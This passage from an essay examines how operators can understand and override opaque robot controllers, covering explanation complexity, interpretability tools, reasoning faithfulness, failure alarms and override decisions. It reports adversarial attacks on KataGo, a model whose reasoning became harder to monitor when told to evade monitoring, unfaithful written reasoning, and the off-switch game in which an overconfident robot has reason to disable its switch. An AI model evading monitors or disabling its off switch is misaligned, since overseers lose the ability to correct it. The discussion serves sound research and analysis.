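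Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask a similar question about the inside of a network. A circuit is a subset of the network's units, and it is sufficient if it alone gives the same output as the whole network. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit with at most u units exists is NP-complete for one given input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers. It also remains if the circuit only has to be nearly the smallest, under any of the five kinds of approximation they considered.

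They also found that a computer can solve an easier problem in polynomial time. It can find a circuit that is sufficient for one input, along with at least one unit whose removal would change the circuit's output. The circuit may contain many units that do nothing useful, but it gives an engineer somewhere to start.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the requirements further. A set of inputs qualifies if it fixes the output with, say, 95% probability and would no longer do so if any of them were left out. It need not be the smallest such set. Finding one for a single decision is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even when the model is a decision tree. But a computer can find one in polynomial time for a neural network's average behaviour over a fixed collection of examples.

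This is compatible with Adolfi and colleagues' finding that single inputs are easier than the general case, because their general case covers every possible input, whereas Bassan and colleagues average over a finite list. An operator who wants to know why the car has just braked is asking about a single decision, which is the hard case for Bassan and colleagues. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey similar results for counterfactual explanations, which say what change to the input would have changed the output. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, these explanations are hard even to approximate.

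All the hardness results are about the worst case. They imply that no method works quickly on every model of a given type, but a particular robot's controller may be an easy case. They also describe how the work grows, without giving the running time for a network of a given size. In practice, programs called SAT solvers can solve many large NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest converting the single-input circuit problem into a form these programs can handle. But the researchers doubt that trained networks are generally easy cases, because existing search methods often return circuits that are larger than necessary or don't match the network on new inputs.

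The complexity classes also don't measure what a person can understand, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A perceptron with a million inputs does well in their table, though nobody could understand a million weights. An engineer rarely needs the smallest sufficient reason. She might accept ten inputs where seven would do, although confirming that even those ten are sufficient can be hard.

### Checking an answer without redoing the calculation

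The main objection to this argument is that people can often judge an answer without repeating the calculation behind it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but one multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. The same holds for one of the problems in the table. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a network's decision is NP-complete, but an engineer can check that a proposed change reverses it by running the network once more. Checking isn't always easy, however, since confirming that a set of inputs is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete.

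Scientists already use opaque networks to guide their research. Duede describes mathematicians who trained one to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians identified the three geometric quantities that mattered most to its predictions and used them to form a conjecture. The network's success gave them a reason to look for a proof, but it didn't count as part of that proof.

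*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* defends a similar policy for astronomy. It recommends trusting opaque methods only where other methods can independently check their results, and argues that in those cases there is little need to understand how the opaque methods work. It also discusses computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if most of them are trustworthy. That view would support relying on a robot's track record, but an operator worried about one decision wants to know whether it is an exception.

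Some individual decisions are easy to check. If an operator tells a robot arm to pick up the blue cup and it reaches for the red mug, she can see that it has chosen wrongly without knowing anything about its parameters.

An operator can't easily judge by looking how hard the arm should grip a glass. A wet glass needs a firm grip and a cracked one a light grip, but on a video feed a force of 5 newtons looks much like 15. Repeating the controller's calculation wouldn't help, because she would only get the same force again. Before the fingers close, she needs something to compare that force with, such as a reading from sensors in the fingertips and a figure for how much force the glass can withstand.

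## What explanations and inspection tools can show an operator

An operator who can't judge a robot's grip on a glass by looking needs something to compare it with. Engineers can try to provide this by building a controller simple enough to read, explaining a decision after the robot has made it, looking for meaningful features inside the network, having the robot write out its reasoning before it moves, or installing an alarm. An explanation that satisfies an engineer with a week to study it may be useless to an operator with two seconds, so the test for each method here is what it would let her do before the glass breaks.

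### Controllers simple enough to read

The most direct way to deal with opaque models is to avoid using them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, people should stop trying to explain black boxes and design interpretable models from the start. Rao's theorem gives her some support, because people can read an interpretable model directly and don't need a simpler explanation, which would be wrong somewhere. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

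An operator gets most of the benefit before the robot starts moving. The simple wheeled robot's two-number rule gives a speed of 0.3 metres a second at one metre from a wall. An operator who knows the rule can tell at once that something is wrong if the robot is going much faster than that. She still can't be sure the rule is good, because a robot that follows it perfectly will drive into a glass door if its distance sensor can't detect glass.

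Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. A model for bail decisions can use facts that are meaningful on their own, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. A small camera image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and an operator can't interpret any of them individually. A neural network is normally needed at present to identify objects such as glasses and hands before a readable rule can apply. Rudin thinks interpretable models could replace black boxes in computer vision too, but recognizing what is in a picture is only part of a robot arm's job. Perhaps too few roboticists have tried to build readable controllers, but her case would be much stronger for robots if someone had one that could clear an unfamiliar table.

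A compromise is to add a simple rule that overrides an opaque controller, such as halting the robot's arm whenever a person comes within 50 centimetres. The operator can understand this rule completely, but it protects people only from dangers that its designers thought of.

### Heat maps of influential pixels

When a car brakes on a road that looks empty, the person in the driver's seat wants to know what it is reacting to. A heat map colours the parts of the camera image that most influenced the decision. To make one, software can cover a small patch of the image with grey, run the network again and record how much the output changes. Repeating this for every patch in a 14 by 14 grid takes 196 extra runs. Faster methods use calculus to estimate every pixel's influence at once.

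A heat map that highlights a plastic bag at the roadside shows the driver that the bag influenced the car's decision, but not whether the network has mistaken it for a child. If the map highlights a parked van instead, she can't tell whether the car has detected feet underneath it or just brakes for vans. Similarly, a highlighted glass may look the same whether a robot arm is about to pick it up or steer around it.

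A map can also look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what trained image-recognition networks had learned by replacing their parameters with random numbers. Some methods still produced nearly the same maps, apparently because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Other methods passed the test. These results are older and the networks did not control robots, but anyone who shows an operator a heat map should know whether the method behind it passes.

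An engineer investigating an accident can compare hundreds of maps and test the hypotheses they suggest. The driver, with a lorry behind her, has only one map and little time to study it, so she would probably do better to look at the road.

### Reading and altering a network's features

A network's features overlap because of superposition, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This second network converts the numbers in one layer into a much longer list, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. Ideally, each entry stands for one thing, such as a hand in view. An operator's console might then have a light for "hand in view". If the light stayed off while a waiter reached across the table, the operator would have a reason to stop the robot's arm before it came near him.

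That console is hypothetical, and experiments on robot models show several obstacles to building it. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that researchers can often name a language model's features from the words that accompany them, but a robot controller outputs movements rather than words. The team therefore looked for features that became active at recurring moments in the robot's motion, such as touching or releasing an object.

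Jin and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder captured the information the robot needed. In simulation, they replaced the numbers in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68% to between 0 and 34.8%, depending on the layer. At one layer, the reconstruction preserved 99.9% of the variation in the numbers, but the robot never succeeded. They attribute this to the way OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. The robot often stalled, and it stayed stalled because the camera view then stopped changing. A newer model, π0.5, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tried. A console might therefore work well on one robot but omit the most important information on another.

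In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked with individual units instead of an autoencoder. They found units associated with words such as "slow" and "low", and increased the activity of groups of them. They tested this on a real arm moving soft toys, with ten runs for each setting. Activating the "low" units made the arm carry a toy penguin along a lower path. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unaltered commands, and the researchers calculated what the altered ones would have been. Activating the "slow" units made the calculated steps smaller. The "high" and "fast" units made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal movement as high and fast.

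A control that lets an operator slow a robot by adjusting units inside its model would be less dependable than an ordinary speed limiter on the motors. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same unit may have a different meaning in another model or task.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made much larger changes. They recorded the activity inside a model during one task, then inserted it while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real arm, the inserted activity made the robot do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials with one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the pair reversed. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position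 in all 50 trials with the inserted activity, but went to the new position without it. The recording was therefore closer to a command to move to a particular place than to a command to pick up an object.

This helps an engineer who wants to know why a robot fails when someone moves the basket, but such information can mislead an operator. Grant and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity, with over 99% accuracy, what kind of instruction it had received. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials. An "instruction received" light would have been correct but misleading, because information can be present in a network without affecting what the robot does.

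Removing a feature is no more reliable as a way to stop a robot. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model. This is probably because the networks store the same concept in several places. The field is also very young. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) states that nobody had yet systematically studied how these models process altered instructions internally.

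### Reasoning that the robot writes out

Some robots write a short text, called a chain of thought, before they act, and then compute their movements from the text and the camera image. An operator can read this text without training in neural networks. If she sees "pick up the knife" when a child is reaching for the same knife, she can stop the robot before it moves. She may also be able to correct the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting a robot's reasoning using human feedback raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

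All this depends on whether the text drives the action. Trinh and colleagues tested it in simulation on a robot model called DeepThinkVLA, using ten tasks and 600 episodes in each condition. They changed the names of the objects in the instruction, in the written reasoning, or in both:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects named | 76.5% |
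| Wrong objects named | The robot's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects named | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

Inserting the correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, so the text clearly matters, but other factors do too. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 percentage points of its normal performance, but it remained 38 points below. All ten tasks used the same scene, and only the words showed what the robot was supposed to do. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene revealed more about the task, naming the wrong objects in the reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points.

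Some parts of a robot's written reasoning may affect its actions more than others. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that DeepThinkVLA's actions were sensitive to the objects named in its reasoning but insensitive to the order of the steps and to words about position. If the text reads "go round the left of the glass", an operator has good evidence that the arm's movement involves the glass but hardly any that it will go left.

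A robot may also write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that planned to pick up a can of soup but took the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the model's plans were always right, and most failures came from the movements. The paper's remedy generates several possible sequences of movements, predicts the result of each in a simulator, and has a separate vision-language model pick the one that best matches the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. The method needs a good prediction of what each movement will do, which is easier to get in a simulated kitchen than in a real one, and it won't help if the plan is bad.

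Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the system chose its action. Suppose a car writes that a fallen tree is blocking the road, then changes lanes. If the reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree isn't there.

The team examined 200 driving samples from Nvidia's Alpamayo models, comparing versions from before and after further training that rewarded better driving. A person judged whether the written reasoning fitted the scene. The further training often improved the planned path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to write more consistent reasoning and had some success, but they acknowledge that consistency can't prove faithfulness. A system could write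 a flawless account of the fallen tree and compute its steering without using that account.

Reasoning text that helps people monitor one version of a language model may be less useful in the next. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes September 2026 documentation for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its design and going further, until people could not read models' reasoning at all. Astra isn't a robot controller,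 but many robot controllers start from language models and may inherit such designs.

Even faithful reasoning takes time to read. One of DeepThinkVLA's texts, about turning a stove knob, is about 50 words long. Most people would need over ten seconds to read it, and the robot writes a new one after every ten steps of movement. Software can read faster, and *When Reasoning Helps Action* describes a monitor that predicts from the first part of the text, before the robot moves, whether the reasoning will turn out to be correct. The operator then no longer reads the reasoning and instead has to decide whether to believe an alarm.

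### Alarms for unfamiliar scenes and likely failures

An alarm only alerts the operator to look and does not explain the robot's decision. Some alarms detect unfamiliar situations by measuring how much the camera images or movements differ from those of past successes. Others also learn from recordings of failures. Unfamiliarity is not the same as failure, since a robot may cope well with a new tablecloth but drop a kind of glass it has handled many times.

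*SAFE* (2025) describes an alarm that computes a failure score at each moment and sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction, which is easiest to follow with a fixed threshold:

1. Engineers record 99 successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. They sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold.
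3. If the next successful run is of the same kind as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order.
4. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and setting off a false alarm.

*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes over the course of a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that a fixed threshold doesn't account for how failure scores normally rise and fall during a task.

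The guarantee applies only to successful runs, so an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it while missing every failure. Engineers can lower the threshold to catch more failures, but this also causes more false alarms.

Step 3 also fails if the new run is not like the old ones, which is when an operator most needs an alarm. The engineers may have recorded their 99 runs in daylight, while the operator works in the evening under coloured lamps. *SAFECAST* (2026) aims to make alarms more robust to changes in the scene or the wording of the instruction, which may invalidate the original calibration.

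When failures are rare, even a good alarm can be false most of the times it sounds. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of failures and also sounds in 10% of successful runs. If the robot fails in 50 out of 1,000 runs, the alarm sounds for 45 of the failures and 95 of the 950 successes, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false. If the robot fails in 44% of runs, as Figure's robot did in its home trials, the same alarm sounds for 396 failures and 56 successes, so the operator should take it much more seriously than with the robot that rarely fails.

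The alarm must also sound early enough. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) evaluates a monitor by its false-alarm rate and the average time it takes to detect a failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began, which is more informative for an operator. For example, an alarm ten seconds into a run gives two seconds' warning if the arm will start to slip at twelve seconds, but it comes too late if the glass broke at eight.

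Ideally an alarm would also identify the problem, because a poor grip and a wrong choice of object call for different responses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested three versions of such a system on a real robot, with five types of failure. They identified the correct type 54% to 57% of the time on tasks included in training, but only 13% to 22% of the time on new tasks, compared with 20% for random guessing. At present, an alarm on a new task may alert the operator to a failure but should not be relied on to identify the type of failure.

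*RESCUE* (2026) argues that engineers should evaluate an alarm together with the intervention it triggers. They can do this by restoring the robot to its state at a given moment and comparing the results of different interventions, including the resources needed to finish the task. An alarm may correctly predict that the glass will fall but come too late to save it. It may also predict a failure that the robot would have corrected if left alone, in which case stopping the arm only causes delay.

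### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Most of these tools rest on the assumption that people who can see more of a system's workings will notice more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested this with decision software. Several of the studies are now some years old, and none of those described here put anyone in charge of a moving robot. Kluttz, Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, described the relationship between explanations and correct decisions as "not conclusive". (Deirdre Mulligan is not the Mulligan of the gardening robot.)

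*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how it weighted each fact, while others saw only its prediction. Participants who could see the weights in the two-fact model were better at working out what it would predict. But people who could see a model's weights were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information probably overloaded them.

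This result is a problem for Rudin's proposal, since the model was about as readable as a model can be. It doesn't refute the proposal, because she also wants engineers to find faults before anyone uses the model, and the participants had no chance to do that. The result suggests that an operator shouldn't have the robot's weights on screen while watching the arm.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked about 1,600 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants advised them, with or without an explanation. People working with the system did better than either could alone. Explanations brought no further improvement, but they made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

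More recent language models produce much more fluent explanations, but the problem persists. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Supporting explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

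Fok and Weld (2023) account for such findings in *In Search of Verifiability* by arguing that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, however well it describes the system's reasoning. For example, if a program names the exit to a maze, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if the program draws the route, the person only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes in five studies with 731 participants, and found that explanations could reduce people's reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking easier.

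Fok and Weld add that most decisions are hard to check, whatever explanation comes with them. A plausible explanation from a robot arm, such as "gripping gently because the glass is cracked", gives the operator no way to check the crack or the grip. A fingertip reading above the limit for that type of glass explains nothing about the controller, but it is enough for her to know she should stop the arm.

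### Systems that professionals can contest

Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan think transparency and explanation are the wrong goals for professional work. They propose contestability, where people can challenge a system's decisions and so help shape how it works. Their main example is software that lawyers use to find relevant documents in a lawsuit. If the software only provides explanations, a lawyer who disagrees with a prediction has to pursue her objection elsewhere. If it is contestable, she can question the prediction, correct it and see what changes without leaving the program.

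Kluttz and colleagues take three design principles from Hirsch and colleagues, who built a learning system for psychotherapy. Developers should introduce the system in stages with expert users who can give feedback. Users should be able to trace a prediction back to what it is based on. They should also be able to ask questions and record their disagreement, so that developers can find harmful patterns across many cases. Kluttz and colleagues mention Google's What-If Tool and LIME as tools that could help. The What-If Tool lets people change the data and compare the results, while LIME uses a simple model to approximate how a complicated one behaves around a single case. They acknowledge that contestable design was still a research agenda when they wrote.

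A lawyer can spend an afternoon challenging software's output on one document, but a robot's operator can't do that while its hand is closing around a glass. She would have to raise most of her objections between decisions. In the evening, she might replay the incidents in which glasses broke that day, mark the moments when she would have gripped differently, and try the controller on the same scene with a drier glass. She could also rule out a whole subtask in advance, such as carrying two wine glasses at once.

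Retraining the robot on an operator's corrections could make it worse, because it will learn her mistakes along with her expertise. Retraining also changes the controller, so its earlier track record may no longer apply. Developers would need to find out whether the operator or the old controller was right in the cases where they disagreed, and test the new version on those cases.

Kluttz and colleagues suggest that professionals set a system's thresholds where they use it, and keep those thresholds in view, instead of accepting the developer's defaults. This would need little new technology. For a robot, the thresholds could include the one for its failure alarm. Someone supervising an arm that clears plastic cups might accept a few more spills for fewer interruptions, but she would want a much more sensitive alarm if the same arm were handing scalpels to a surgeon.

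## When an operator has good reason to override

When an operator and her robot disagree and no explanation or alarm settles the matter in time, Millar and Kerr would have her defer to the robot if it has the better track record.

### The argument from track records

Millar and Kerr consider a robot an expert if there is strong evidence that it can consistently perform a well-defined set of tasks that people associate with human expertise, and that its results are on average better than the average human expert's. A driverless car would qualify as an expert driver if its safety record beat the average driver's by a margin that experts had agreed on. Because the definition compares averages, a robot can qualify even if the best human experts outperform it or it does badly on some kinds of cases.

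Millar and Kerr next appeal to what they call the "normative pull" of evidence. If the best available evidence suggests an action is the most likely to turn out well, one ought to take it. A pharmacist should recommend acetaminophen for a high fever over a less effective drug, and by the same reasoning people should let a robot decide when it gets better results than they do. Millar and Kerr take this idea from evidence-based medicine, but in the account they quote, doctors should combine research findings with their own clinical expertise when they treat an individual patient. A doctor who knows her patient has a damaged liver may well choose another drug, however well acetaminophen works on average.

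Millar and Kerr's argument covers only disagreements where both sides have something in their favour and someone has to act at once. If there is time, people can compare the robot's reasons with the expert's. If the robot has plainly malfunctioned, as Watson did when it took Toronto for a US airport, anyone may correct it. Millar and Kerr argue that experts who disagree usually feel the evidence is clearly on their side, so an emergency doctor's confidence that she is right doesn't settle the matter. The only systematic difference left is that one option comes from the source with the better record.

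Suppose the operator overrides the robot anyway and the patient recovers. Millar and Kerr call this moral luck, the philosophers' term for cases where our judgement of a person depends on things outside her control. Before the outcome was known, her successful override looked the same as an unsuccessful one. They conclude that occasional successes can't justify overriding, just as one patient's recovery can't justify prescribing the worse drug.

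Millar and Kerr admit that the only evidence in favour of a robot nobody understands is its past success. They call it a paradox that evidence-based reasoning leads a hospital to adopt a robot whose individual decisions nobody can support with evidence. One of them is "deeply sympathetic" to doctors who would rather trust human intuition, but they concede that this sympathy is of little help in deciding who is liable, especially if the robot is right in nine cases out of ten and the human in seven.

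### Nine in ten against seven in ten

Nine and seven are only illustrations, but they show how much a disagreement should worry an operator. Suppose a robot arm has to pass a wine glass on the left or the right. Only one side is clear, and it is the left as often as the right. The robot chooses correctly 90% of the time and the operator 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong when the robot is wrong than when it is right. In 100 such cases, the average results are:

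| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 63 | 27 |
| Robot wrong | 7 | 3 |

The operator and the robot disagree in 34 cases, and the robot is right in 27 of these, or about 79%. If she steered the arm her way every time, she would save seven glasses and break 27. Her opinion is still informative, because the robot is wrong 10% of the time overall but 21% of the time when she disagrees with it.

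The operator should therefore override the robot only in the kinds of cases where she is more accurate than it is. This holds for any two-way choice, even if their errors aren't independent. Cases where both are right add equally to both scores, so whichever has the higher score must have been right in more of the disagreements.

An overall score can hide such cases. Suppose low sun shines into the robot's camera in 5% of cases, and in these the robot is right 40% of the time and the operator 80%. When they disagree in low sun, she is right about 86% of the time. The robot's overall accuracy can still be 90%, and if she takes over only in low sun, their combined accuracy is 92%.

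To use this rule, someone has to measure both the robot and the operator on cases with low sun. The engineers should pick the category first and then test it on new cases. If they look back through a month of work and try enough categories, they will find one in which she did better just by chance.

### Stopping instead of steering

Millar and Kerr compare the robot's choice with the human expert's, but a robot's operator can often reject both by pressing the stop button. Suppose the few seconds' delay from a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed hazard counts as 100. If p is the probability that the robot is wrong, the expected harm is 100p from letting it continue and 1 − p from stopping, since the stop is needless only if the robot was right. Stopping does less expected harm when p is greater than 1/101, or about 1%.

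When the operator and the robot disagree about the wine glass, p is about 21%. Her options then have these average costs:

| Operator's choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Let the robot continue | 20.6 |
| Steer the arm her way | 79.4 |
| Stop the arm | 0.8 |

The same disagreement justifies an operator in stopping the robot but not in substituting her own manoeuvre. She can be justified in stopping it even if she believes it is probably right. So even if Millar and Kerr are right about whose choice to follow, that doesn't mean she should leave the robot alone when she can stop it in time and stopping has little downside.

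The 21% figure depends on left and right being equally likely, but most hazards are rare. Suppose someone's hand is in the arm's path at one moment in 1,000, and the operator thinks she sees a hand but the robot detects none. If she is still right 70% of the time and the robot 90%, whether or not a hand is there, the chance that a hand is really there is about one in 3,900. An operator this inaccurate would see hands in 30% of empty scenes and stop the arm constantly. If she wrongly saw a hand in only one empty scene in 200, the chance would be about 1.5%, which is enough to justify stopping. For rare hazards, her false alarm rate therefore matters more than her overall accuracy.

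The operator's errors may also be correlated with the robot's. Both may do badly in dim light, for example, especially if she is watching through the robot's camera. In the wine glass example, if she were wrong every time the robot was wrong, she would never be right in a disagreement and would have no reason even to stop the arm. But she would have to share about 98% of the robot's errors before p fell below 1%. A more serious effect of correlation is that she is less likely to disagree when the robot is wrong. Both are wrong in three cases out of 100 if their errors are independent and in ten if the overlap is complete, and nobody stops the arm in those cases.

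Suppose instead that halting a car in the fast lane does 50 units of harm whether or not the car was right. The operator should then stop it only if p is above 50%, so a disagreement that puts p at 21% isn't enough. If halting is as bad as the hazard, she gains nothing by it and has to choose between the car's manoeuvre and her own, and Millar and Kerr's advice applies in full. Engineers can change this by making stops safer, for instance with a car that slows gradually and pulls over when its driver presses the button.

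### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, generally favoured the formulas. But he also described a case in which anyone should overrule one. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Sticking with the prediction would be silly, however good the formula's record is, because that record comes from predictions about people who could walk.

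Someone who overrules the formula here has her reason before she knows the outcome, so she isn't relying on luck. The broken leg is easy to verify, it obviously bears on the outcome, and the formula has no input for it. Millar and Kerr might answer that experts always feel that their evidence is clear, but these criteria don't depend on anyone's feelings.

A robot's operator can apply the same test if she knows what the robot can sense. Suppose a colleague phones and tells her that the floor behind the next door is covered in oil. The robot's camera can't see through the door and nobody has told the robot about the oil, so its decision to go through at full speed can't have taken the oil into account. That gives her a good reason to stop it.

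Opacity causes more trouble when the robot could have sensed what the operator noticed. If she sees a crack in a glass that is also in view of the robot's camera, she can't tell whether the controller has already allowed for it. The gentle grip that worries her may be the robot's response to the crack. Operators may also treat minor problems as serious enough to justify an override, and experiments are needed to measure how well they tell the difference.

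A robot may have the right sensors but no experience of the situation. A car trained on dry roads can detect snow, but its record on dry roads is poor evidence of how it will steer on ice. Millar and Kerr compare some robot errors to those of human experts who are inexperienced with a new kind of case. They also accept that experience can settle a disagreement between a senior doctor and a far less experienced one. By that standard, a person who has driven on snow for twenty winters should prevail over a car that has never driven on it. If she has never driven on snow either, the car's inexperience isn't enough reason for her to override it.

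### KataGo's weakness

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, is far stronger than any human player. It is not a robot, but it provides unusually good evidence that a decision-maker with a superb record can have a weakness people can recognize.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker.

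A Go expert on the team learned the tactic by studying the attacker's games. The expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning. In the games it lost, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Millar and Kerr note that Watson displayed its confidence in its top three answers, which they consider a weak kind of explanation. Anyone who used KataGo's confidence in this way would have learned of the danger too late. Longer calculation helped, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home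 computer.

A person who knows about the rings therefore has good reason to overrule KataGo when it ignores a threat to one, even though she would lose to it in almost any ordinary game. She can give her reason in advance, and it works repeatedly, so her success isn't luck. This is strong evidence that a better overall record doesn't guarantee better decisions in every kind of case.

The evidence is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know where the weakness lies. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before. The positions that expose it are also rare unless an opponent sets them up deliberately. A robot clearing tables has no opponent, but a car may have one if someone paints misleading lines on the road.

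KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. This defeated the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against an updated version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. In the results below, the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
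|---|---|
| Adding hand-picked ring positions to the training games | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | 42% |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design | 78% |

The attackers still used rings but varied their size and the stones inside them. People handle these variations about equally easily, but the networks didn't reliably apply what they had learned from one variation to another. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. A human expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand. The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions.

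The newest version in these tests dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a robot's weakness is gone because the manufacturer says it retrained the robot after an accident. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect a program against one fixed attack, so the retraining may cover only that accident, and the operator should ask whether anyone has tested the robot on variations of it.

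### Robots that decide whether to defer

Computer scientists have also studied deference from the robot's side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants to do whatever is valuable to a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The action has a value U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Switching off has a value of 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

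Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the expected value of the robot acting at once or switching itself off, whichever is higher.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting for a person who always decides correctly has an expected value of 6, because she allows the good action and prevents the bad one. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she errs less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot should defer to a person whose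 error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong, which is the wine glass rule applied to the robot's choice instead of the person's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. A robot that is quite sure of its action and thinks the person is unreliable has reason to disable its off switch. This may be acceptable if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, since it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, but it is alarming if the robot is merely overconfident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, making a robot unsure about everything would make it much less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

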